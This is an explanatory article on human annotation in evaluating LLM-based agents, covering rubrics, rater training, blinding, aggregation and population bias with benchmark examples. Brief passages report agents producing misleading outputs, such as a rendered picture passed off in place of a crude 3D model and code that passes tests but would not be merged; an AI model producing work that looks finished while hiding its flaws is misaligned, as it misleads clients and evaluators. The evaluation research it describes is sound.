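# Human annotation in the evaluation of LLM-based agents: method, cost and population bias

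## What human annotation of an agent is

Human annotation is a way of evaluating AI agents in which people score or rank the agents' outputs. Researchers and companies use it when they have no dataset of correct answers and no metric for quality, as with a research report or a reply to an angry customer. It is expensive and slow, and the annotators may not want the same things as the people the agent serves.

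### Agent, trajectory and deliverable

A large language model (LLM) produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. In *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents*, Mohammadi, Li and colleagues (2025) define LLM agents as autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that use an LLM to reason, plan and act. The model works in a loop. It receives a task, picks an action such as running a script or opening a web page, and uses the result to pick its next action. Du, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on the Optimization of Large Language Model-based Agents*, distinguish an agent, which starts actions, chooses its own tools and corrects itself, from a model with tools, which runs them when prompted.

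The software around an agent's model runs the loop, supplies the tools and returns the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating this software and the model together. Mohammadi and colleagues compare testing an LLM alone to examining an engine, and testing an agent to examining the whole car under various driving conditions.

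An agent's run leaves two things to examine, the trajectory and the deliverable. The trajectory is the record of the agent's steps. According to the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, it typically contains the initial instruction, the agent's commentary, its tool calls and what the tools returned. The deliverable is the finished product the agent hands over. For some tasks, the deliverable is a change in the world rather than a document, and the trajectory can then mislead. In an example from Anthropic, a flight-booking agent ends by saying it has booked the flight, but success depends on whether the reservation exists in the database.

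Suppose the owner of three bicycle shops gives an agent two years of daily sales and asks which promotions raised revenue. The agent opens the file, finds that one shop has no figures for eleven days, drops those days, fits a statistical model, hits an error, repairs its script, draws four charts and writes a nine-page report. All of that is the trajectory, the dropped days and the error included. The deliverable is the report, with the code and the cleaned data file. A rater, meaning any person who judges an agent's work, could face quite different questions about it:

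| Question to the rater | What the rater needs to see | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| How clear is the report? | The report | A score from 1 to 5 |
| Does it answer what the owner asked? | The request and the report | Yes or no |
| Do the conclusions follow from the numbers? | The report, the code and the data | A score, or a list of errors |
| Was it sound to drop the eleven days? | The trajectory | Yes or no, with a reason |
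| Which of two agents' reports would you rather use? | Both reports | A or B |
| How do four agents' reports compare? | All four reports | An order from best to worst |

A report may read well and still rest on a bad decision that shows up only in the trajectory. Anthropic nevertheless advises developers to grade what the agent produced rather than the path it took, because agents regularly find valid approaches that nobody had planned for. This is a sensible argument against checks that require a fixed sequence of steps. It is weaker when the output leaves out something its reader would want to know, and eleven missing days in a sales analysis may well be an example.

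The bicycle shops are invented, but *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a real online platform with the same set-up. Users upload their own data and a request, receive two complete analyses by agents running on different models, and choose the one they prefer. Each analysis consists of the report, the source code, the generated files and the execution log, so users can judge both the deliverable and the trajectory. Because a choice alone doesn't show why a user preferred one analysis, the platform also lets users tick reasons: more accurate, more complete, better report, better charts, better code, faster, or "other" with a written explanation. Users could not judge "better code" or "faster" from the reports alone.

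### Objective and subjective evaluation

A program can check parts of the shop owner's report without a rater, such as whether the code runs, whether the total revenue matches a known figure, and whether the document contains a chart. This is objective evaluation, in which a fixed computation produces the same verdict every time. Mohammadi and colleagues rate such checks as the most consistent and reproducible method, but inflexible for open-ended work.

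Even objective evaluation depends on human choices, since somebody has to decide what to compute. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test in which agents reproduce published research. A researcher then found, among other faults, that the grading program rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after the faults were fixed and the model was run with less restrictive software around it.

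*A Survey on Large Language Model based Autonomous Agents* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) defines subjective evaluation as measuring an agent's abilities through human judgement. It recommends this method where no evaluation dataset exists or a quantitative metric is very hard to design, as when evaluating an agent's intelligence or user-friendliness. The evaluation is subjective because a person's judgement supplies the result, even if the rater follows a rubric (a written list of criteria) or checks a plain fact, such as whether a chart agrees with the table beside it.

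Wang and colleagues divide subjective evaluation into human annotation and the Turing test. In human annotation, raters directly score or rank the outputs of various agents. One of their examples is a study of "generative agents", simulated characters in a virtual town, which used 25 questions across five areas of ability. Another study asked raters whether a simulation tool helped people design rules for online communities. In the Turing test, raters try to tell an agent's output from a human's.

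Neither human annotation nor the Turing test was common at the time of the survey. Of the 29 systems and benchmarks in its table, published between July 2022 and August 2023, five used human annotation, one used the Turing test, and 27 used some form of objective evaluation. Three of the five combined human annotation with objective measures, as the survey tentatively recommends.

### How the Turing test differs

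In Alan Turing's original 1950 test, an interrogator exchanges text messages with a human and a machine, each trying to pass as the human. The machine passes if the interrogator cannot reliably tell which is the person. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (Mitropolsky, Neumarker et al., 2026) states this criterion as a formula that also covers machines imitating other machines. The imitator passes if whoever is guessing is right with probability at most 1/2 + ε, where ε is a small margin above chance.

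In human annotation, raters judge how good an agent's work is, whereas in a Turing test they judge whether a person or a machine produced it. Good work can therefore fail a Turing test and still pass human annotation. If the sales agent delivers nine tidy pages within minutes, a rater may know at once that no person wrote them, but the shop owner may still be delighted.

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, say the test measures substitutability, meaning whether a system can stand in for a person without anyone noticing. In their five-minute games, interrogators took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when its instructions told it to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang, and 36% of the time when its instructions were minimal. The model was the same in both conditions, so the gap reflects presentation.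 Interrogators also cited linguistic style and the flow of conversation much more often than knowledge or reasoning when explaining their choices. These results fit a criticism, which Mitropolsky and colleagues trace back to 1981, that success in the test reflects human cultural and stylistic habits more than general capability.

Turing test results also depend on who the judges are. When another model, LLaMa-3.1-405B, played the same sort of character, paid participants from the online platform Prolific judged it, not the human witness, to be the human in 65% of games, while psychology undergraduates did so in 45%.

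### Why it matters, and its three problems

Wang and colleagues argue for subjective evaluation because agents usually exist to serve people, so their evaluation should reflect a human standard. They also list "high costs, inefficiency, and population bias" as objections, but don't define these terms.

- Cost is the money an evaluator spends on finding, instructing and paying raters, and it climbs when only an expert can judge the work.
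- Inefficiency is the slowness of collecting judgements one person at a time, and of collecting them again whenever the agent changes.
- Population bias is the error that arises when the people who judged differ from the people whose judgement the evaluation is meant to represent, in ways that affect the verdict.

The term "population bias" is older than LLM agents. *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (2019) applies it to any dataset or platform whose users differ from the original target population. Its example is social media, where women are more likely to use Pinterest and men are more active on forums like Reddit. For an evaluator, the target population is the most important part of the definition. Having too many left-handed raters does not harm a verdict on sales reports, but having no raters who have run a shop may.

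Population bias also weakens the argument for human annotation. The need for "a human standard" is a reason to ask people only to the extent that they resemble the people the agent will serve.

Du and colleagues make a similar case in a survey that covers newer work. They say human evaluation is necessary for tasks that are subjective or lack clear quantitative metrics, such as those involving creativity, coherence, emotional intelligence and some specialised reasoning. They also describe it as costly, difficult to scale and prone to variability, and write that automated evaluation has become the primary approach for agents.

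Where Wang and colleagues had population bias, this list has variability, and the two are easy to confuse. Variability is the scatter of judgements from one rater to the next. It shrinks as raters are added, and bias does not. If n raters drawn independently from the same pool each give a score, the expected squared error of their average is

b² + σ²/n

where σ is the spread of individual scores and b is the gap between the pool's average opinion and the target population's. Take a five-point scale with σ = 1 and b = 0.3. With 25 raters the typical error is √(0.09 + 0.04), or about 0.36 points. With 400 raters it is √(0.09 + 0.0025), or about 0.30. Sixteen times as many raters have removed nearly all the scatter and none of the bias.

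### The parts of the method

Every human annotation study has the same five parts, and a weakness in any of them carries through to the result.

Researchers first choose the tasks, either by writing a fixed set or by letting users bring their own, as DSArena does. For pass-or-fail tests, Anthropic recommends tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict, but human annotation has to cover many tasks that could not meet that standard. Researchers must also decide how many times each agent attempts a task, because agents behave differently from run to run and a single attempt may not reflect how an agent usually performs.

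The rater pool is the group of people who give the judgements. Mohammadi and colleagues distinguish user studies, audits by domain experts, and annotation by crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. On DSArena, the raters were 779 users over four months. Each judged an answer to their own question about their own data, so they knew what they had wanted, but they may not be typical of everyone who needs data analysed.

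The evaluator then decides whether the rater sees only the deliverable or also the trajectory, whether the rater sees one agent's work or several agents' work side by side, and what to hide. Sun and colleagues hide the models' names until the user has voted and randomly assign the two analyses to positions A and B, to keep the models' reputations and the screen position from influencing the vote.

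The response format is the form the judgement takes: a score, a ranking, or a pairwise comparison, which is a choice between two outputs for the same task. Annotators can add reasons or written comments to any of these.

The last step is aggregation, the rule that turns many judgements into one result. The choice of rule can change the result. Suppose three raters give one report 5, 5 and 1, and another report 4, 4 and 4. The second report wins by the mean, 4 to 3.67, but the first wins by the median, the middle score, 5 to 4. Turning pairwise votes into a ranking requires a statistical model. DSArena uses the Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each system a single strength value.

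### Labels for evaluation and labels for training

People also judge agents' work in order to train agents, and the two activities can look identical to the rater. The difference is that training uses the judgements to change the agent, while evaluation only measures it. Du and colleagues describe two common training methods. In one, experts write example trajectories containing the reasoning, actions and observations that a good agent should show, and developers train the LLM to imitate them. In the other, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use people's preferences between outputs to train the model to produce more of what they liked.

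The same vote can be used both to evaluate agents and to train them. Sun and colleagues present their votes as a leaderboard and as data for training future agents. An evaluator who reuses judgements this way has to record which were used for training and which for evaluation. If an agent is trained on one group's preferences and then scored by that same group, its score may rise without its work getting any better for anyone else, and any bias in the group affects both the agent and the measurement.

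## Tasks without reference answers or clear metrics

An agent's task can resist automatic grading for several different reasons, and the reason affects who has to do the judging.

### Why a program may be unable to grade the work

Some tasks have many acceptable outputs. Two agents could each prepare a good slide deck for a board meeting without sharing a chart or a sentence, so comparing their decks with a reference deck would reveal little about either. Reference tests for software can also reject acceptable work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that the tests accompanying a code change can be too strict for evaluating models, because developers write them to validate that specific change. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe one remedy, in which an LLM adjusts the tests to fit the function names and error messages the agent chose.

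On other tasks, quality depends on who made the request. In *LH-Bench*, Gupta and Chandwani (2026) had agents turn source documents into courses made of videos, animations and slides, each for a particular audience. A chapter that suits a newcomer would waste a specialist's time. A competent expert can judge a board presentation for others, but a course like this has to be judged by the person who requested it or someone with the same needs.

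Quality can also be aesthetic or social. Gupta and Chandwani's agents also built working web pages from Figma design files. Such a page may run without errors but have colours and spacing that don't match the company's. Similarly, an agent may grant an angry customer the correct refund in a message that makes the customer angrier. A database query would show the refund but not the customer's reaction to the message.

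A new task has no dataset because nobody has done it before. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, asked models to design new AI evaluations, for which no reference answers could exist, and had its own researchers score the designs. The researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The lack of a dataset is sometimes temporary, since people can collect good examples once a task becomes common. Until then, they tend to rely on impressions. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests that most people who follow AI progress on hard-to-verify tasks go by their daily experience with the models.

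The last kind of task has an automatic check, but the check measures only part of what matters. This case is the easiest to miss because the check returns a precise score that doesn't show what was left out. Software projects are a good place to measure the problem because they have both tests and people who decide whether a change is good enough.

### Code that passes its tests

Developers usually propose a change to a shared project as a pull request. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, reviews it and either merges it or asks for changes. Most coding benchmarks replace this review with unit tests, small programs that run the code and check its results.

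METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared automated tests with human review on 18 real issues from two large open-source projects. Human maintainers had needed 1.3 hours on average to resolve each issue. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each one without seeing the human developers' tests, and its code passed all of them 38% of the time. METR staff then read 15 of the agent's submissions, one per task, and found none that a maintainer could merge as it stood.

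The contrast between 38% and zero is less dramatic than it looks, because only four of the 15 submissions had passed the tests. The faults that METR's staff recorded are more informative:

| Fault | 11 submissions that failed the tests | 4 submissions that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
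| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

As expected, submissions that passed the tests had better core functionality. They were almost no better in other respects, though four submissions is a very small sample. METR's staff estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing submission mergeable, a third of the time the original work had taken. The staff were not maintainers of these projects, and both projects have unusually strict standards.

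In a second study, METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 pull requests by agents running on five models. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of 500 real software issues that grades solutions with unit tests. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a submission came from an agent or a person. They reviewed each one much as they normally would, then accepted it or requested changes and gave a reason.

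METR also mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged months or years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR treated that figure as the highest score to expect and divided the agents' acceptance rates by it, so an agent with a 34% acceptance rate would score 34/68, or 50%. Even after this correction, the agents scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the agents' submissions that pass the tests.

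Maintainers rejected some of the changes over style or the project's conventions. They rejected others because the change broke other code or did not solve the problem, which the tests had missed. The tests seem to reject valid solutions only rarely. In a small side check of 27 issues, maintainers found only one where this had happened.

The study tested agents from 2024 and 2025. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the size of the gap may be quite different for agents of late 2026. Each agent had a single attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise the work after a review. METR thinks better prompting could remove many of the problems and does not present the gap as a fundamental limit on what agents can do.

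The 68% also shows that a maintainer's verdict is a noisy measurement. These maintainers rejected about a third of the changes that their own projects had once accepted, though on average they rated the human changes as 90% of the way to being mergeable. Much of the disagreement was probably about finishing touches, but replacing tests with people still exchanges one kind of error for another.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a benchmark released in October by the company behind the coding agent Devin, grades agents' code changes on whether a maintainer would merge them. More than 20 open-source developers wrote the grading criteria in advance, each spending over 40 hours per task. Tests and AI judges apply the criteria, so no maintainer reads the agents' code. A change that fails any "blocking" criterion scores zero, and any other change earns a weighted share of the points. At its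 release the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%. That is an average of points earned, so it does not mean that 45.5% of the model's changes were fit to merge.

In an example from the first version of FrontierCode, a maintainer's criterion caught a fault that no test of the program's present behaviour could have caught. The task was to create a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a project. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the others directly. Lu and colleagues note that users would see exactly the same text either way. But if someone later changed where the function sends its warnings, only the first line would go to the new place. The maintainer had made this a blocking criterion, so the solution failed.

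FrontierCode uses human judgement once, when a maintainer writes the criteria, rather than for each agent submission. This saves a great deal of reviewing, but it depends on the maintainer foreseeing what will matter.

### Breaking a judgement into factual checks

If maintainers can write down their standards, perhaps architects, accountants and doctors can too. Supporters of detailed rubrics hold that a task often looks subjective only because nobody has yet listed what a good answer contains. On this view, people may argue about whether a report is good, but not about whether its total cost is within 1% of the right figure.

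The best evidence for this position comes from Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026), in *MKA*, a Google DeepMind benchmark of 200 professional tasks in 83 occupations. In one, a workforce analyst has to trace staff leave through charts of 15 departments and produce a branded workbook. An experienced professional spent three to eight hours on each task, assembling the input files, producing a model solution and writing the rubric. The rubrics have 71 criteria on average, each with a weight from 1 to 5. A deliverable's score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets:

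score = Σ wⱼsⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and sⱼ is 1 if the deliverable meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't.

To test whether people apply these rubrics consistently, Singh and colleagues took one deliverable from each of 50 tasks and had three experts grade it independently, without knowing which model had produced it. The experts marked each criterion as passed or failed. Any two of them gave the same mark 99.8% of the time, and all three agreed on 99.7% of the criteria. An AI judge that saw the rubric and the deliverable, but not the input files, agreed with the experts 96.2% of the time.

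This is a remarkable level of agreement for such complex work. Some of it comes from how Singh and colleagues set up the comparison. They used only criteria with weights of 3 to 5 and left out some redundant checks that strong deliverables had passed, to keep passes and failures balanced. That balance, if anything, makes agreement harder to reach. The more important reason, which they give themselves, is that the rubrics specify computed values, tolerances, required fields and explicit formatting rules. Experts can agree that a cell contains the right number and still disagree about whether the workbook is any good, or whether the number deserved a criterion at all.

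Gupta and Chandwani tried a similar approach on work where taste plays a larger part. Their rubrics for the Figma tasks cover events a judge can observe in the agent's trajectory, such as whether the agent recorded the design's standard colours and spacing before building any components. Three AI judges from different companies scored the same 92 runs, first with eight rubrics written by an LLM and then with four written by experienced front-end engineers. Agreement among the judges rose from 0.46 to 0.60 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

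Gupta and Chandwani attribute the improvement to the engineers' expertise. This is plausible, but the number of rubrics halved at the same time, and cutting vague or overlapping criteria could have produced the same improvement. All of the agreement is also between AI judges, which may make the same mistake.

The comparison with a person came out much worse. A front-end expert compared 135 pairs of finished pages without knowing which agent had made each page or how the AI judges had scored it. On individual runs, agreement between the expert and the AI judges was barely above chance, with a kappa of 0.08 for scores of the finished page and 0.06 for scores of the process. The low agreement on process is not very surprising, since the expert was looking at pages and the process rubrics concern how the agent worked. The low agreement on the finished page is harder to excuse, because the expert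 and the AI judges were assessing the same thing.

Over many runs, the two methods agreed on the main result, with both ranking the agent Gemini CLI last. The expert chose its pages in 31% of their comparisons, compared with 57% for Codex and 55% for Claude Code. The AI judges gave Claude Code a small lead over Codex, but the expert's votes showed no reliable difference between the two. With only one expert, it is impossible to tell how much of the disagreement on individual pages comes from weaknesses in the rubrics and how much from that person's taste.

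MKA and LH-Bench measured different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Singh and colleagues compared how a person and an AI judge applied the same criterion to the same deliverable, whereas Gupta and Chandwani compared a rubric score with an expert's opinion of the whole page. A person and an AI judge could agree very closely when applying a rubric, even if its scores matched the expert's overall opinion poorly.

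### What checkable criteria leave out

Some of the loss occurs when the evaluator chooses the tasks, before anyone writes a rubric. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR acknowledging this about its well-known measurements of how long a task AI models can complete. All the tasks allowed automatic scoring, which METR says tends to make them less open-ended and to reduce "the need for sensible value judgments". An agent with poor judgement would therefore lose few points on them.

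There is reason to expect agents to be better at the parts of a task that a program can check than at the parts it can't. Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful attempts, has driven progress in coding and mathematics because a program can verify the solutions. The method is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to appear. If training improves mainly what programs can check, an evaluation that leaves out everything else will tend to overrate the agent.

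Adding up criteria can also hide a serious error. Suppose the owner of the three bicycle shops grades the sales report on ten criteria. Nine cover figures and charts and have a weight of 3 each. The tenth, with a weight of 5, is whether the report recommends the right promotion. A report that gets everything right except the recommendation scores 27/32, or 84%, yet would lead the owner to spend money on the wrong promotion. FrontierCode's blocking criteria prevent this. Singh and colleagues decided against an all-or-nothing score because, with more than 70 criteria per task, one small slip by the agent or the AI judge could reduce the score for the whole deliverable to zero. Both choices are reasonable, and both depend on someone's opinion about which faults are serious enough to fail the whole task.

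A rubric also has trouble with anything its writer did not expect. The agent in the bicycle example dropped eleven days of missing sales figures. A rater who noticed could ask whether those days fell during a promotion, but a rubric would catch the problem only if its writer had anticipated missing days. The same applies to an unusually good idea that nobody requested. The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects, found that even detailed rubrics fell short. GDPval, which covers 44 occupations, relies mainly on experts choosing between two deliverables.

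These omissions may also explain why the rubrics in LH-Bench could separate the weakest agent from the others but did poorly on single pages. A rubric will order two outputs correctly if they differ more in the qualities it covers than in those it omits. A large difference between agents is likely to appear in scores averaged over many tasks. But when two pages are similar in quality, the omitted qualities can easily decide which one a person prefers.

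### When a rubric can replace overall judgement

A rubric can replace overall judgement if experts can state what a good output needs before they see one, and if they would accept the outputs that score well. The first condition holds for much of the work in MKA, such as financial schedules and engineering calculations. It holds fairly well for code in mature projects, whose maintainers have long experience deciding what to merge, although turning that experience into criteria took them more than 40 hours per task.

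High agreement on individual criteria doesn't establish the second condition, so it needs a separate test. An evaluator can ask experts to judge each deliverable in a sample as a whole, without seeing the rubric, and then check whether the rubric ranks the deliverables in the same order. The sample should include deliverables that are close in quality as well as ones that clearly differ. Lu and colleagues describe how FrontierCode's task writers also test their rubrics by trying to earn a passing score with a deliberately bad solution, and then trying to fail with a valid but unusual one. If either attempt succeeds, the rubric needs more work.

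Passing such a test once is not enough, because agents improve and begin to fail in new ways. Four models of an earlier generation already routinely met 6,396 of MKA's 14,284 criteria. Singh and colleagues therefore report results on the remaining criteria separately. The best model they tested, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 56.6% on these. As agents meet these criteria too, they will increasingly differ in qualities the rubric doesn't cover, and people will have to look at whole deliverables again to identify them.

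A rubric can catch errors in work whose value lies in its overall effect, such as a page design or a delicate letter, but it shouldn't decide which version is better. The same is true when quality depends on the person who asked for the work, unless that person writes the rubric. The shop owner could write one for a single sales report, but that would probably take longer than reading the report.

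## How raters score an agent's work

The result of a human annotation study depends on who the raters are, what they know about the work, what question they answer and how researchers combine their answers. The Remote Labor Index documents nearly all of these choices, which makes it a useful example. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, produced it jointly with Scale AI, which sells human annotation to AI developers and so has a commercial interest in showing that evaluation needs people.

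In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on the platform Upwork. The work includes architecture, animation, product design, game development and data analysis. Each project consists of a brief, the input files and the freelancer's own deliverable, which took a median of 11.5 hours to make and cost a median of $200. An agent gets the brief and the files, and must produce the finished work without asking questions. The main measure is the automation rate, the percentage of projects on which raters judge the agent's deliverable to be at least as good as the freelancer's.

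### Choosing and training raters

Some researchers recruit raters who do the work for a living. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers on more than 6,000 text tasks, or roughly ten per task. Such workers are harder to recruit for Mazeika and colleagues' benchmark, because its projects range from ring design to music. Its raters were a mix of trained workers and subject experts.

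The raters first studied videos and documents about the procedure. They had to judge the work as a "reasonable client" who had commissioned the project, setting aside their own taste. They also had to allow a "zone of acceptable error", which meant not penalizing the agent's deliverable for a minor flaw or inessential omission if the freelancer's had a similar one. The training also covered typical faults of AI work, such as nonsensical text in images.

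It is sensible to tell raters to judge as a client would, because a rater who dislikes pastel colours can still recognise that a client would accept them. But raters then have to guess what somebody else would think, and two raters may imagine quite different clients. The original clients, who knew what they wanted the work for, do not score it.

Mazeika and colleagues revised the instructions and audited the raters until at least 85% of judgements matched on a random subset of projects. The final version reached 94.4%. Raters can learn to make the same mistake this way, but the process is far more careful than what some paid raters describe. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on US data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, lists unclear evaluation metrics, time pressure and inadequate training among the problems.

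### Hiding who did the work

Blinding means hiding information from raters that could sway them but has no bearing on quality, especially which system did the work. In practice, someone removes names from the files, gives each deliverable a random code, and keeps the key from the raters until they have finished. DSArena hides the models' names from its users, and METR also hid from maintainers whether a human did the work.

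Blinding can fail even after the systems' names are removed. An agent may leave its name in a file's metadata, or open every report with the same kind of summary. A simple check is to ask raters, after scoring, which system they think did the work. If they guess right much more often than chance, their scores may partly reflect their opinion of the system.

In the Remote Labor Index, raters compare a "reference deliverable", which they know a professional freelancer made, with an "alternative deliverable", which they know an AI made. The reference is labeled so that raters can see the level of work the original client accepted. But raters who have just studied a list of typical AI faults will probably look harder for faults in the agent's work than in the freelancer's.

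*RAVEL* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of writing agents, compared texts by three models with texts by professional writers in blind pairs. The model's text won in 10.5% of cases and replaced the professional's text as the reference. Some of those professional texts might have won if the comparison had not been blind.

Researchers could occasionally present a second freelancer's deliverable as the alternative, without telling the raters, to test whether they hold agents to a stricter standard. This would also show how often a competent professional passes, which the automation rate does not measure. METR's result for human-written code changes suggests that this pass rate could be well below 100%.

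### What raters see, and for how long

Raters for the index open both deliverables on a web platform that displays dozens of file formats, from spreadsheets to 3D models. They compare the finished files, not the trajectory. This is reasonable for commissioned work, since clients rarely watch freelancers work, but it means raters have to inspect the files properly. For one architecture project, an agent running on GPT-5.5 delivered a convincing picture of a redesigned bathroom and a crude, untextured 3D model. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the picture came from an image generator and not from the 3D model, a fact nobody could discover from the picture alone.

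Mazeika and colleagues asked raters to spend at most 20 minutes comparing an agent's deliverable with the freelancer's, and at most 30 minutes comparing two agents' deliverables. Raters took 11.4 and 17.4 minutes on average. They could stop and fail the project as soon as they found a flaw that made the deliverable unusable.

These limits suited the agents of 2025, whose errors were often glaring. Mazeika and colleagues expected judging to take longer and agreement to fall as agents improved. An example from the 2026 results suggests why. A ring designed by Claude Fable 5 looked much better than earlier agents' attempts, and only a closer look showed that the prongs were amateurish. Early stopping also makes failing a deliverable quicker than passing it, which gives a tired rater some reason to look for a fatal flaw and move on.

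### The form of the answer

Researchers can put the question to raters in several ways. For the bicycle-shop sales report, the options might look like this:

| Format | Example question | What it yields | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Could the owner use this report? | A success rate | A near miss counts the same as a hopeless attempt |
| Numerical (Likert) scale | How good is the report, from 1 to 5? | A grade that shows partial progress | One rater's 3 may be another's 4 |
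| Rubric items | Does the report give revenue for each shop? | A list of what is right and wrong | Anything missing from the list goes unjudged |
| Overall judgement | All things considered, is it as good as a professional's report? | A verdict that can take in unexpected faults | The reasons stay hidden |
| Step-by-step marking | Was this action sensible? | The point at which the work went wrong | Slow, and hard to add up |

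The formats overlap. In the Remote Labor Index, raters give an overall judgement on a three-point scale, which then works as pass or fail:

1. The agent's deliverable does not satisfy the brief as well as the reference, or is of significantly lower quality, such that a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the reference, and a reasonable client would accept it.
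3. It also exceeds the reference in overall quality.

Scores of 2 and 3 both count towards the automation rate. The wording of the scale combines two questions, whether a client would accept the work and whether it is as good as the freelancer's, which can have different answers. Suppose a client would pay for an agent's logo even though the freelancer's is slightly better. The agent's logo doesn't fit a 1, because the client would accept it, or a 2, because it is slightly worse than the freelancer's. Raters presumably rely on the zone of acceptable error in such cases, but they may disagree about which errors fall within it.

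Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics for each project, but found that a deliverable could satisfy the rubric and still fall short of professional standards, particularly in design. They switched to an overall judgement, like those reviewers give of scientific papers and grant applications. This is also quicker, because a rater can go straight to a serious fault without working through a list.

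Raters also write a justification for each verdict. Mazeika and colleagues sorted the justifications from roughly 400 evaluations by type of fault. Poor quality affected 45.6% of deliverables, missing parts 35.7%, corrupted or unusable files 17.6%, and inconsistencies between files 14.8%. Some videos lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. The true frequencies are probably higher because raters could stop at the first fatal flaw.

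A pass rate is a poor measure of progress when agents fail nearly every project. The six agents in the original results had automation rates between 0.8% and 2.5%, or two to six of 240 projects. To distinguish the agents, Mazeika and colleagues also had raters compare two agents' deliverables directly, judging which came closer to completing the project and which had the higher overall quality. These comparisons showed clear differences among the agents.

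### Scale use, halo and order effects

A five-point scale would also have shown partial progress, but raters use such scales unevenly. Suppose one rater gives agent A's report a 4, and another gives agent B's report a 3. The first rater's scores average 4.2 with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 0.4. The second rater is harsher, with an average of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1. Researchers can put both on a common footing with

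z = (score − rater's average) / rater's standard deviation

Researchers can correct for differences between raters by subtracting each rater's mean score and dividing by that rater's standard deviation. Agent A's report then gets (4 − 4.2)/0.4 = −0.5, and agent B's gets (3 − 2.5)/1 = +0.5, so agent B's report is better by its rater's standards despite its lower raw score. The correction is safe only if researchers assign reports to raters at random. If the first rater received better reports, it would erase a real difference. Anchors, short descriptions of the work that deserves each score, help raters use the scale in the same way from the start, but somebody has to write them for every kind of task.

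Asking one rater for several scores risks the halo effect, in which an overall impression influences the scores for qualities the rater should judge separately. A rater who likes the charts in the sales report may give it a 5 for accuracy without checking any figures. In the worst case, four scores hold no more information than one. To reduce the effect, researchers can assign each quality to a different rater. They can also test for it by including an attractive report full of wrong numbers and checking its accuracy score.

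The order in which raters see the work can also affect their scores. An average report may look excellent after three bad ones, and in a side-by-side comparison a rater may favour whichever report comes first. Mazeika and colleagues randomise the order when raters compare two agents. Individual raters may still favour the first report, but over many comparisons the effects cancel out. If agent A wins 60% of comparisons when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, a balanced order gives 55%, and the ten-point gap measures the order effect. When raters compare an agent with a freelancer, they always study the freelancer's work first to learn what a finished project looks like.

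### Combining several raters

Three raters judge each deliverable independently, and the majority decides. This helps a great deal when good work is rare. Suppose that only six of 240 deliverables deserve to pass, and that a single rater wrongly passes 3% of the others. That rater would produce about seven false passes, more than the number of real ones. If three raters make such mistakes independently, the chance that at least two of them wrongly pass the same deliverable is

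3e² − 2e³

where e is each rater's error rate. With e = 0.03, this comes to about 0.26%, or less than one false pass among the 234 bad deliverables.

The calculation is valid only if the raters make mistakes independently. A faked picture that fools one rater may well fool all three, and they will then agree on the wrong answer.

Mazeika and colleagues re-examined every deliverable that raters had passed, but only a sample of those that had failed. Two of the researchers regraded one deliverable from each of 50 random projects and found no case in which raters had wrongly failed good work. With 50 cases, the rate of such errors is at most 5.8% with 95% confidence, which is a loose limit for a benchmark whose best score was 2.5%. Because auditing passes can only lower a score, any remaining error in the 2025 figures is more likely to have made the agents look worse than better.

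### From 2.5% to 21%

The best agent in October 2025, Manus, automated 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026, the Center for AI Safety was reporting 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, has since ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first with 21.25%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 20.83% and Claude Fable 5.1 with 17.92%. The top two differ by only one project out of 240, so their order means little.

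In Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, raters manually compare an agent's work with a freelancer's deliverable and score it on a three-point scale, with the majority of three ratings deciding the result. The grading was still the same when Fable 5 led the table. *RLI* acknowledges that this method is too slow and expensive for frequent tests of new agents.

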